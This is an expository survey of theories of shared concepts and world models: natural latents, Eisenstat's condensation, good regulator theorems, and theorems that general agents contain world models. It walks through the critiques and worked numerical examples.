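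Wentworth and Lorell's general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice. Under this bound, someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, so their best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. Counting the two errors separately, as in the formula above, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

The median is not itself a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, because both also indicate roughly how biased the coin is, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits. The bias is a better candidate, but it is never fully redundant. A second batch of the same size always adds about half a bit of information about the bias, whether the batches contain a thousand flips or a million. As the batches grow, this half bit becomes a smaller share of the total information about the bias.

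In a gas at equilibrium, temperature plays the role of the bias. All chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and chaos makes the detailed states of well-separated chunks roughly independent given that temperature. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within one part in a hundred million. If we estimate the temperature from each of two such chunks and round to the nearest thousandth of a degree, the results differ less than 0.2% of the time. By the formula above, any latent that makes the chunks independent must determine the rounded temperature to within 0.01 bits. So even if Bob has no word for heat, his model contains the temperature if it explains everything the two chunks have in common.

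### Two bits that usually agree

The guarantee fails in a much simpler case. Let X₁ and X₂ be bits that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and agree 90% of the time. All four combinations occur, so if a function of X₁ always equals a function of X₂, both functions must be constant. A constant doesn't explain why the bits tend to agree, so there is no exact natural latent.

Alice could use X₁ as her latent. Mediation is then perfect, but someone who sees only X₂ remains uncertain about Alice's latent by

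−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

A constant latent has no redundancy error, but it leaves unexplained all 0.53 bits that the two observations share. A comment on David Lorell's *Redux* (2026), written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, proves that any non-constant latent that is a function of the two bits has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits. The four combinations form a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, in which neighbours differ in one bit and share the other. If a latent gives two neighbours different labels, the bit they share doesn't determine the label, which adds half of the 0.47 bits to the error. Any non-constant labelling must change at least twice around the ring.

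Alice and Bob can disagree here even if the bits have a common cause. Suppose a hidden switch sets both bits, and each bit independently differs from the switch 5.3% of the time. The bits then agree 90% of the time, as before. If Bob's latent is the switch and Alice's is X₁, both latents mediate between the bits, but neither is a function of the other.

More observations solve the problem. With five such bits on each side, each side's majority matches the switch 99.86% of the time, which leaves less than 0.015 bits of uncertainty about the switch. Any latent that explains the agreement between the two groups must then determine the switch to within 0.03 bits.

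### Common information

Information theorists studied the two conditions separately in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of X₁ and X₂ in 1973 as the entropy of the largest variable that someone could compute from either one alone. This is the size of the largest redundant variable. Aaron Wyner proposed a different definition in 1975, the smallest amount of information about the pair that a mediator can carry. The mutual information always lies between them:

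C_GK ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C_W

The Gács-Körner common information, the mutual information and the Wyner common information are equal exactly when an exact natural latent exists. For the two bits that usually agree, they are 0, 0.53 and 0.87 bits respectively. The hidden switch is a mediator that achieves Wyner's minimum. A latent can therefore be the most compact explanation of the data even though other learners aren't guaranteed to have it.

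By contrast, all three quantities equal 1.85 bits for the flicker-free screen cut down the middle. The natural latent has nine values: the block lies wholly in the left half, wholly in the right half, or across the cut in one of seven rows. You can tell which from either half of the screen, and the halves share no other information.

### How demanding are the assumptions?

This nine-valued latent is a strange concept because it includes the block's row only when the block straddles the middle. It satisfies both conditions exactly, but only because of where the frame was cut. With a horizontal cut, the natural latent would instead include the column of a straddling block. Alice and Bob can therefore have different exact natural latents for the same frames if they split the frames differently. The theorem assumes that they use the same split.

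Chan, Lang and Jenner made this objection to all of Wentworth's definitions. They describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position reveals which side, so this information is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the displacement between them, and the displacement need not reveal anything about the side. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred split, because influences are local. An evolving creature's senses do not mix the states of five distant patches of space. One of the critics remained sceptical, since physicists often use centres of mass. Locality rules out the most contrived splits, but it can't decide between the two cuts of the screen, because both are local.

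Assuming agreement on predictions is milder in one respect, because Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two observations. But the theorem requires exact agreement, which learners might reach with unlimited data but might not with less. In the Game of Life, an observer with enough compute to run the rule and one who can only track gliders will make different predictions, so the theorem does not apply to them.

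Many useful concepts fail the mediation condition, which requires Bob's latent to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Bob is the agent that earns a reward only when the block is in the left half, he can forget the row even if it is the same in every frame. Alice's concept of a row then has no counterpart in his model. The guarantee therefore suits general-purpose predictors better than specialized agents.

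An exact natural latent exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity that each determines on its own. Meeting this condition often requires observing large enough pieces of the world. You can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. It is closer to redundant across large pieces of tissue, because each contains the animal's DNA. The general properties of dogs require even larger pieces. One dog may have three legs, but two random groups of a thousand dogs will give nearly the same picture of the species. Larger pieces also improve Wentworth and Lorell's error bound, which gets worse as the number of separate observations grows, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

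### Latents that no observation settles

Redundancy, as defined above, requires each observation to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a looser version, which they call a stochastic natural latent. One observation may leave the latent uncertain, as long as the other would not reduce the uncertainty. In a reader's example from *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror still doesn't know the exact temperature, but may learn almost nothing more about it from the person's skin.

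Stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, but they give a weaker guarantee. Alice could add the result of a private coin toss to her latent without violating the looser conditions, and Bob's latent could not determine that result. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. In the bathroom example, the deterministic latent would probably be whether the mirror fogs at that temperature.

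This is easy to show when the conditions hold exactly. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof for the approximate case in August 2025, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it, which they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). The flaw does not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, because that theorem uses the stricter definition throughout.

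In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof that, for any two observations with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most C times that of any stochastic latent. He produced the proof with the help of language models and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. The first proof had C = 1,771, and later contributions reduced it to 96. The best possible value is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to lie between 2 and 5. With C = 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits, which a constant latent already achieves whenever the observations share less than 0.96 bits of information.

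### What the critics said, and what has changed

The 2025 theorem about Alice and Bob addresses some of the criticisms made in 2023, including the most serious one, which concerned infinite limits. Soares had examined a successor to the telephone theorem, which defined abstractions as the information that survives when someone repeatedly forgets one variable and redraws it from the rest. He found that the theorem held only for infinitely many variables, and that the infinite case was not the limit of the finite ones. He objected that real systems have only finitely many variables. Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated the difficulty of extending his results to finite approximations. The 2025 theorem meets this objection because it needs only two observations and has explicit error bounds. Wentworth and Lorell had described the handling of approximation as a major piece missing from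 the earlier work.

Soares also criticised a theorem that Wentworth hoped would explain why good summaries have a simple mathematical form, because it assumed that a small summary exists. Soares thought this was close to assuming the conclusion, and Wentworth agreed that it was a large gap. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly objected that no theorem supported the claim that the world's summaries are small, and Wentworth admitted that he had been overexcited when he presented the matter as nearly settled. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle it either, since it covers what follows if a natural latent exists but not how often one does.

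It also doesn't guarantee that Alice could carry out the translation. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that information theory doesn't account for how a learner encodes what it knows. If Bob stores an encrypted copy of the row, his latent determines the row, but without the key Alice might need longer than the age of the universe to read it. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said he was working on it. The new theorem still measures only information, so the encrypted copy would count as a shared concept.

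Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that three years of theory had produced no major experiment, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as a claim about the real world. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on small image-recognition networks, but that it was hard to know what an experiment would measure until he had worked out more of the details. The 2025 paper contains no experiments on learners either. Its case that minds will use natural latents rests on two plausible but informal arguments, not on a theorem about learning. The first is that a predictor with limited memory should favour the smallest mediator. The second is that a system that has to cope with the loss of any one input should favour redundant information.

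Soares guessed that once the definition is loose enough to admit windows, there will be very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which of them it uses. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it considers one latent at a time. "Dog" may be a natural latent for a large collection of dogs, and "grey dog with three legs" may be one for a smaller collection, but a finite learner can't keep a concept for every collection it could form. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation instead compares whole systems of latents. Its motivation is very similar to that of natural latents, according to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026).

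## How can a whole set of concepts be picked out, rather than one at a time?

Condensation treats learning concepts as a filing problem. A learner stores what it knows about its observations in separate pieces, and wants to answer questions about any of the observations by looking up as little as possible. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Eisenstat defines scores for such filing systems and proves that two systems with good enough scores contain roughly the same concepts. The theory addresses the internal organisation of a code, which Shani identified as a gap in information theory.

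A model in this theory has one latent variable Λ_S for every non-empty set S of observations. Λ_S contributes to the observations in S and to no others. Most of these latents can be empty, but the latents that contribute to an observation must together determine it.

The score of a set A adds up the information in every latent that contributes to at least one member of A:

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | latents for larger sets that contain S)

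where the sum runs over all S that overlap A. Anyone who looks up Λ_S also has to look up the latents for larger sets that contain S, so Λ_S only costs what those latents leave uncertain. Since the latents in the sum determine the observations in A, the score can never fall below the entropy of A. If it equals that entropy for every set at once, Eisenstat calls the model a perfect condensation.

Suppose two observations, X₁ and X₂, share one bit, and each also has two private bits. The table compares four ways to organize these five bits.

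| Filing system | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Score of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit under both, private bits under their own observation | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All five bits in one combined latent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A full copy of each observation under its own name | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All of X₁ under both, the rest of X₂ under X₂ | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest possible score | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Only the first system reaches the minimum in every case. The combined latent makes a learner read about X₂ even when it needs information only about X₁, and the full copies make it read the shared bit twice.

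### Compression and condensation

Ordinary compression minimizes the length of the whole record, so only the last column matters. Three of the four systems store everything in 5 bits, so this criterion does not favor the one that separates the shared bit. Minimum description length has the same limitation when it compares models by total length alone.

Abram Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), illustrates the difference with an information desk. The clerks answer questions from notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the pile of notebooks small. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so differential equations go in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects. Otherwise, a visitor who asked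 about both would get the same mathematics twice.

This argument depends on visitors who ask several questions at once. If everyone asked about one observation at a time, the full copies in the table would do as well as the perfect condensation. Demski finds it hard to justify this assumption, or the rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag, except by their results. The review suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. The full copies would then do worse even with single questions, because they take up 6 bits instead of 5.

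### Nested clusters

Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang apply the scores to 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups whose members lie fairly close together. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the diagonals.

An autoregressive model generates the points one after another, predicting each from all the earlier ones. The first point gets a perfect score, but looking up the last point alone requires the information about all 36. A model that generates the whole picture from one latent vector, as many image generators do, is worse still, because only the full set of points gets a good score.

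A layered model does much better. It has one latent for the shape, which contributes to all the points, one for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster, and one for the remaining noise in each point. Suppose the shape takes 2 bits, each group centre 8, each cluster centre 4 and each point's noise 6, and that the shape and a point's centres can be determined exactly from that point. The whole picture then contains 250 bits. Looking up the last point requires 250 bits in either of the first two models but only 20 in the layered one. Looking up two points in the same cluster requires 26 bits, because they share everything but their noise.

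Real clusters score slightly above these minimums, because one point gives only a fairly accurate estimate of its cluster's centre. The excess in a single point's score is the uncertainty about the shape and centres that remains after seeing that point.

### When is a condensation perfect?

In general, the excess has two parts:

score(A) − H(X_A) = D(p‖q) + H(Λ_A | X_A)

Here X_A is the observations in A, and Λ_A is all the latents that contribute to any of them. The last term is the uncertainty about these latents that remains once the observations are known. It accounts for the combined latent's excess of 2 bits when a learner looks up X₁. The other term is the KL divergence between the latents' true distribution p and a distribution q in which each latent depends only on the latents for larger sets that contain its own set. It accounts for the extra bit that the full copies add when a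 learner looks up both observations.

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 gives the conditions under which there is no excess for any set:

1. Every observation, on its own, determines all the latents that contribute to it.
2. For someone who knows the latents for all larger sets that contain S, Λ_S carries no information about any other latent, except possibly those for smaller sets within S.

### What two good filing systems have in common

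Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observations. For any set S of these observations, Alice's bundle is all of her latents that contribute to every member of S, and Bob's bundle is defined the same way. By Theorem 5.15, the two bundles determine each other.

The proof extends the argument for natural latents. Let S contain X₁ and X₂. Each determines Alice's bundle. Bob's latents for X₁ determine X₁, and his latents for X₂ determine X₂, so each group also determines Alice's bundle. The two groups are independent given the latents they share, which are Bob's bundle. As in the earlier proof, Bob's bundle must therefore determine Alice's. The proof covers larger sets by repeating this step, adding one observation at a time.

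The theorem doesn't guarantee that individual latents match. In the two-observation example, Alice might store her first private bit unchanged, while Bob stores whether that bit equals the shared bit. Both have perfect scores, but recovering Alice's private bit from Bob's private latent also requires the shared latent. The guarantee is trivial for a single observation, because the bundle is equivalent to the observation itself. It is as strong as possible for the set of all observations, because no larger set exists. The bundle is then a single latent, and Alice's and Bob's versions differ only in their labels.

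Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect scores, where some of the information in Alice's latent may be in Bob's latents for neighbouring sets. It lets us choose a wider family of Bob's latents and bounds the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains given that family. Leaving one of Bob's latents out of the family adds little to the bound if the observations to which it does not contribute nearly determine Alice's latent. Further terms measure how far Bob's latents violate the independence condition. For two observations, this gives the same kind of error bound as the natural latent theorem.

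### From condensations to natural latents and back

Gillen and Chiang prove that a condensation contains many variables that approximately satisfy mediation and redundancy, the two conditions for a natural latent. If all the scores are within ε bits of their minimum, the observations in any group are independent to within ε bits, given all the latents that contribute to at least two observations in the group. Taken together, those latents can also be determined from the group with any one observation missing, with at most ε bits of uncertainty.

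This is only a weak natural latent, because a single observation may not be enough to determine it. If X₁ and X₂ share a bit that X₃ lacks, that bit can't be determined from X₃. The latent is an ordinary natural latent only if nearly everything that any members of the group share is common to all of them. The points in one cluster meet this condition, apart from the error in estimating the centres. All 36 points together do not, because they all share a shape but only points in the same cluster share a centre.

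The reverse construction is simpler. It files the natural latent under the set of all observations and each raw observation under its own name, and it leaves the other latents empty. If the natural latent meets both of its conditions to within ε bits, every score is within 2ε bits of its minimum. The theorem that Alice's and Bob's exact natural latents determine each other is then a special case of Theorem 5.15. Condensation therefore covers more complicated structures, but below the top level it guarantees only that Bob's whole bundle determines Alice's latent.

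### Data that don't condense

Perfect condensations are rare. Two observations have a perfect condensation only if they have an exact natural latent, so even two bits that agree 90% of the time don't have a perfect condensation. Demski points out that some data can't be condensed even approximately, because learning one variable can increase the information that two others share.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin flips, and let X₃ record whether they match. Any two of these determine the third, so the lowest possible score is 1 bit for a single observation and 2 bits for any larger set. Alice can file the first flip under X₁ and X₃, and the second under X₂ and X₃. Her scores are all minimal except the one for X₃, which is 2 bits instead of 1. Bob can instead treat X₁ as the derived variable, filing X₂ under X₁ and X₂, and X₃ under X₁ and X₃. Only his score for X₁ is too high.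 The two systems are equally good, but the latent filed under X₁ and X₃ is the first flip for Alice and X₃ for Bob, and these are independent.

The theory also takes the division into observations as given. Demski notes that this division already imposes a conceptual frame, and prefers to think of the observations as questions the learner cares about. On the 8×8 screen, the choice of division determines whether "row" is a concept. If two frames share a row and have independent columns, a perfect condensation assigns the row to both frames and each column to its own frame. If a single frame is the only observation, there is only one latent, which doesn't separate the row from the column. If each pixel is an observation and the position contributes to all of them, looking up a pixel in the middle of the screen takes 5.6 bits, although the pixel's entropy is only 0.41 bits.

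Finally, the number of scores doubles with each extra observation. Gillen and Chiang's 36 points have about 69 billion non-empty subsets, and the screen's 64 pixels have about 18 billion billion. Even if a learner could check all these scores, the theory doesn't include the computation needed to get an answer from the latents once the learner has retrieved them.

### Eisenstat's varieties of objectivity

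In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, which doesn't require a single observation to determine a latent. It requires that:

- only a limited number of latents are non-empty;
- any sufficiently large share of the observations to which a latent contributes nearly determines it;
- the latents approximately satisfy the independence condition.

In Eisenstat's example, each observation is the sum of rolling two dice from a collection whose biases are unknown. One sum reveals little about either die, but many sums involving the same die reveal its bias. Wentworth and Lorell sorted the rolls of a single die into two batches. That is less convenient here, because each sum involves two dice, and a batch that works for one die may not work for the others.

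How closely two learners must agree then depends on whether their latents are well separated, meaning that no two contribute to nearly the same observations. If both models are well separated, their latents match one to one, and each latent nearly determines its counterpart. If only Alice's model is well separated, Bob's latents fall into groups that match hers. If neither is, a small set of Bob's latents still nearly determines each of Alice's, and vice versa. Eisenstat says that theorems like these can be proved, but has so far described them only informally.

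In the weakest kind of agreement, which may be the most common, each learner can approximately translate the other's concepts, although the concepts don't correspond one to one. For example, suppose Alice and Bob both describe a random walk, which moves one step up or down at each tick. Alice's top latent is the walk's position at tick 500, and she describes the two halves separately. Bob cuts the walk at different ticks, so he has no latent for tick 500. But if he knows the positions at ticks 480 and 520, he can estimate Alice's latent with a typical error of about 3 steps, compared with 22 steps for someone who knows only where the walk began.

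Pictures of ordinary objects raise a related problem. A latent for a tree's overall shape contributes to a large region, and a latent for one of its branches contributes to part of that region. An observer can work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch if the branch is much smaller than the tree, but not if it is nearly as large. The theory has trouble separating the two concepts when the branch is that large. Eisenstat wants to extend the theory to such cases, including models of magnets that have structure at every scale.

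If the scores are low, the second and third requirements of almost perfect condensation hold at least approximately. The converse needs an extra assumption, because the new standard is designed to allow a single observation to reveal little.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what agents can have in common without assuming this. But Demski thinks the mathematics doesn't yet reflect this difference, since it describes conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling. That set is correct only relative to the observations the agents agreed to start from.

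### From theory to programs and networks

The theorems describe good condensations but don't give a way to find one. In *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* (2026), Gillen sketches a version of condensation for individual data, such as a single image, in which programs replace probability distributions. A main program produces the data using a list of stored strings. To score part of the data, we delete as many strings as we can while the program still produces that part correctly, then add the lengths of the remaining strings and the main program.

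For an image of two red squares on a black background, Gillen expects a good model to have one string for the concept "red square" and one for each square. A single red pixel needs both the general string and the string for its own square, so it scores poorly. The full set of pixels in one square needs the same two strings, but its score is nearly optimal.

The sketch fails for a random string of bits in which 70% are ones. A thousand such bits contain about 881 bits of information, but storing each one in a separate string takes at least 1,000 bits, so recording the 70% saves no space. The model can save space by grouping the bits, but then it has to retrieve a whole group to look up one bit. Gillen credits Eisenstat with a remedy, in which the main program assigns a probability p to each of the other strings, and that string counts as −log₂ p bits instead of its length.

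An experiment published in April 2026 computed condensation scores for features of real language models. It extracted features from a network's activations on 50,000 short passages, using a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which the activations vary most), and random directions. It assigned each feature to the word positions it correlated with, then compared the scores with those for storing every word separately.

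On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where one of its features responded to "once upon a time there was a". But principal component analysis did best on a task in which the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. The autoencoder used up its few features on individual words, while the principal components divided all 50 words into broad groups.

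On random passages from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately. The observations were word positions, and the fifth word of one random passage has no particular relation to the fifth word of another, so this result doesn't show that the passages had no concepts in common. The experiment also didn't test Eisenstat's central claim. Testing it would require training two models separately, checking that both score well, and comparing their latents.

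## Does competent behaviour force an agent to learn a model of its world?

Natural latents and condensation both assume a learner that already predicts its observations well. Another family of theorems assumes that an agent succeeds at tasks and derives what it must have learned. These theorems are usually about world models, which approximate how the environment changes in response to actions. If success requires a world model, two agents that do equally well in the same environment must have at least that in common.

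### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that chooses an action R in response to the state S of a system. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z, and the regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator maps each state to a single action.

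To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome.

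Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system, and they conclude that the brain must model its environment. But the mapping can be trivial. If a room stays at 20 degrees as long as nobody opens the window, the best regulator keeps the window shut whatever else happens, and by this definition it is a model of the room. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the definition is so permissive that it applies even to systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need one. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees S directly, so the regulator has nothing to infer. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, although these are more complex than necessary.

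In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth repaired the result by giving the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only later receives one of many possible tasks. The tasks must be varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system lead to different optimal actions in at least one task. An optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must then store exactly its Bayesian belief about the system's state, in some encoding. This belief deserves to be called a model much more than the window rule does, but it describes the system's state and not how actions change it.

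Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, dropped the requirement that the regulator be optimal and let an observer supply the model. Their regulator only has to keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable joint states. An observer can then interpret each of the regulator's internal states as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. Every successful regulator has a model in this sense. However, the window regulator needs only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept such trivial models, and they treat beliefs as part of the observer's stance towards the system.

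### Robots without maps

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) denied that intelligent behaviour needs an explicit model. He divided a robot's control system into parallel layers, each connecting perception directly to action. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another kept it wandering. The layers exchanged little information and shared no central description of the room. Because the robot could always look again, it used the world itself as its model. Brooks's robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Jordanous (2020) describes the approach as inspired by evolution, with layers of reactive behaviour that operate independently.

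Brooks's robots are good evidence that some competent behaviour needs no explicit model. But a robot that avoids obstacles has one fixed task, while recent theorems concern agents that can cope with changes to the environment or pursue any goal they are given. In these theorems, information that is only implicit in the agent's behaviour also counts as a model, and Brooks's argument did not rule out models of that kind.

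In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent with low regret under a rich enough range of interventions, or changes to the environment, must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates its data. For example, suppose an agent has to point to where the block will appear after someone raises the column variable. It must respond differently to programs A and B, because under B the row changes too. In 2025 Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to sequences of decisions.

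### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

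A simple goal is to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually, and it may also require taking a particular action there. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n, and a composite goal can be met by completing any one of several sequences. The agent receives a goal and acts without randomness. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate and is zero for an optimal agent.

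The proof is a procedure for working out P from the agent's choices. Suppose a button moves the block one column to the right with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise does nothing. The agent can bring the block back between tries. It receives a goal with two alternatives:

- open with the left button, then have the right button work more than k times in ten tries;
- open with the right button, then have it work at most k times in ten tries.

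The opening press commits the agent to one alternative. The button has a 65% chance of working more than six times and a 38% chance of working more than seven times. An optimal agent therefore opens with the left button for k = 6 and the right button for k = 7. An observer who sees only this switch can estimate P as 7/10. An agent with δ = 0.5 may switch too early or too late, but it can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. It must therefore switch at k = 6, 7 or 8, which puts the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

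Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete table of transition probabilities. Each try adds two steps to the goal, one to press the button in the right state and one to get the required result. With the opening press, ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 101, which allow 50 tries, the error is at most 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. At depth 501, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals this probability to within 0.10.

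Rare transitions are easier to miss. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014 for an optimal agent, which is larger than P. The most likely number of successes in 50 tries is then zero (61%), so the agent chooses between these goals as it would if the transition were impossible.

An agent whose goals all concern the next state has to rank its actions but doesn't need to know how likely each result is. If one button reaches the target 90% of the time and another 60%, the best choice is the same as with 9% and 6%. Richens and colleagues prove that knowing such an agent's policy, even an optimal one, doesn't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability. Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects, so every policy is optimal.

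They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, the error stayed near 0.16 regardless of goal depth, probably because the agents themselves were wrong about the environment. The procedure worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

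But these agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates, and the procedure recovered them from the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Random choices, simpler goals and hidden states

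*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for its first press picks the better alternative half the time. It therefore does at least half as well as the best agent, but its choice reveals nothing. Randomness also weakens the bound. For P = 0.5, 50 tries and δ = 0.25, the error is at most 0.14, compared with 0.08 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

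Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures instead of counting successes. With the 70% button, three successes in a row (34%) are likelier than one failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are not. An optimal agent's two choices therefore imply that P³ > 1 − P > P⁴, which puts P between 0.682 and 0.725. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, rather than as 1/√n.

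A further extension covers agents that can't see the state of the environment, even when every state looks the same. Such a blind agent could hardly learn anything about the world, but the result still holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After the opening press, an agent that presses buttons at random will eventually complete all its tries, so it does as well as any other agent. Only the opening choice requires knowledge, and the agent may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result.

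### A table hidden in a policy

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as containing one. The 2025 theorem relies on that broad sense. It shows that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to predict or plan. An agent with a stored list of switching points could make the right first press for each of the either-or goals without predicting any frames.

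This claim is still stronger than the observer's interpretation in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, because the probabilities recovered from a competent agent must be close to the real ones. An observer with enough freedom in choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute to an agent can describe even a purely random one as rational, but those beliefs need not be true.

One might object that the goals are really questions about probabilities, since an agent that can always tell whether "more than six times in ten" is the better bet has in effect answered a question about P. Richens and colleagues see an advantage in this. Their proof requires competence at only about n goals for each transition, or roughly 100,000 goals with 50 tries each for the environment in their experiment. Training on a limited set of simple tasks might therefore give an agent the knowledge it needs for every other task.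 Cifuentes's goals weaken the objection, since "three successes or one failure" looks more like an ordinary choice between two plans. But the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that is good at many useful tasks but bad at these goals.

The theorem also doesn't require the agent to learn a compressed description. For a block with 49 positions and four buttons, the table has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries. If each button moves the block one step in its own direction, a rule of a few lines can replace them all. The theorem doesn't distinguish an agent that has found the rule from one that has memorised the table. It also holds if the positions are numbered in a scrambled order. The theorem assumes the states are given, so someone has to turn the pixels into positions before it applies.

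The table may also omit causal facts. Suppose one variable affects another within the same state. The table is enough to plan for any goal in a fixed environment, but almost every table is compatible with either direction of causation. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent could therefore excel at every task on the screen without knowing whether program A or program B was running.

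### What the agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires regret to be low only on average over a set of tests, and allows the agent to randomise. In each test, the agent bets yes or no on a prediction of the kind used in predictive-state representations. If the chance of yes is 0.8, the right bet wins 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%. An agent that bets wrongly with probability w therefore falls short of the best possible win rate, 0.8, by 0.6w, which gives a regret of 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w. If its regret on such tests is 0.05, it can bet wrongly at most about 7% of the time. When the chances are nearly even, either bet wins about half the time, so low regret reveals little about what the agent has learned.

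Yes-or-no bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bet on every test. To recover the probabilities, an observer can offer the agent a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds to see when the agent switches. With ten lotteries, the mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/400, so an average regret of 0.01 allows a typical error of up to 0.15. Because these tests refer to observations, the result avoids the odd case of the blind agent that succeeds without knowing it.

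The same bets show when an agent needs memory. In the even process, whose runs of 1s all have even lengths, an agent that remembers only the last symbol can't tell whether it has seen one 1 or two since the last 0. Suppose it must bet whether the next 0 will come either immediately or after exactly two more 1s. The chance of this is 75% after two 1s and zero after one. An agent that always bets no has no regret after one 1, but after two it wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, a regret of two thirds. If the two cases are equally common, its average regret is one third. Always betting yes gives a higher average regret of one half.

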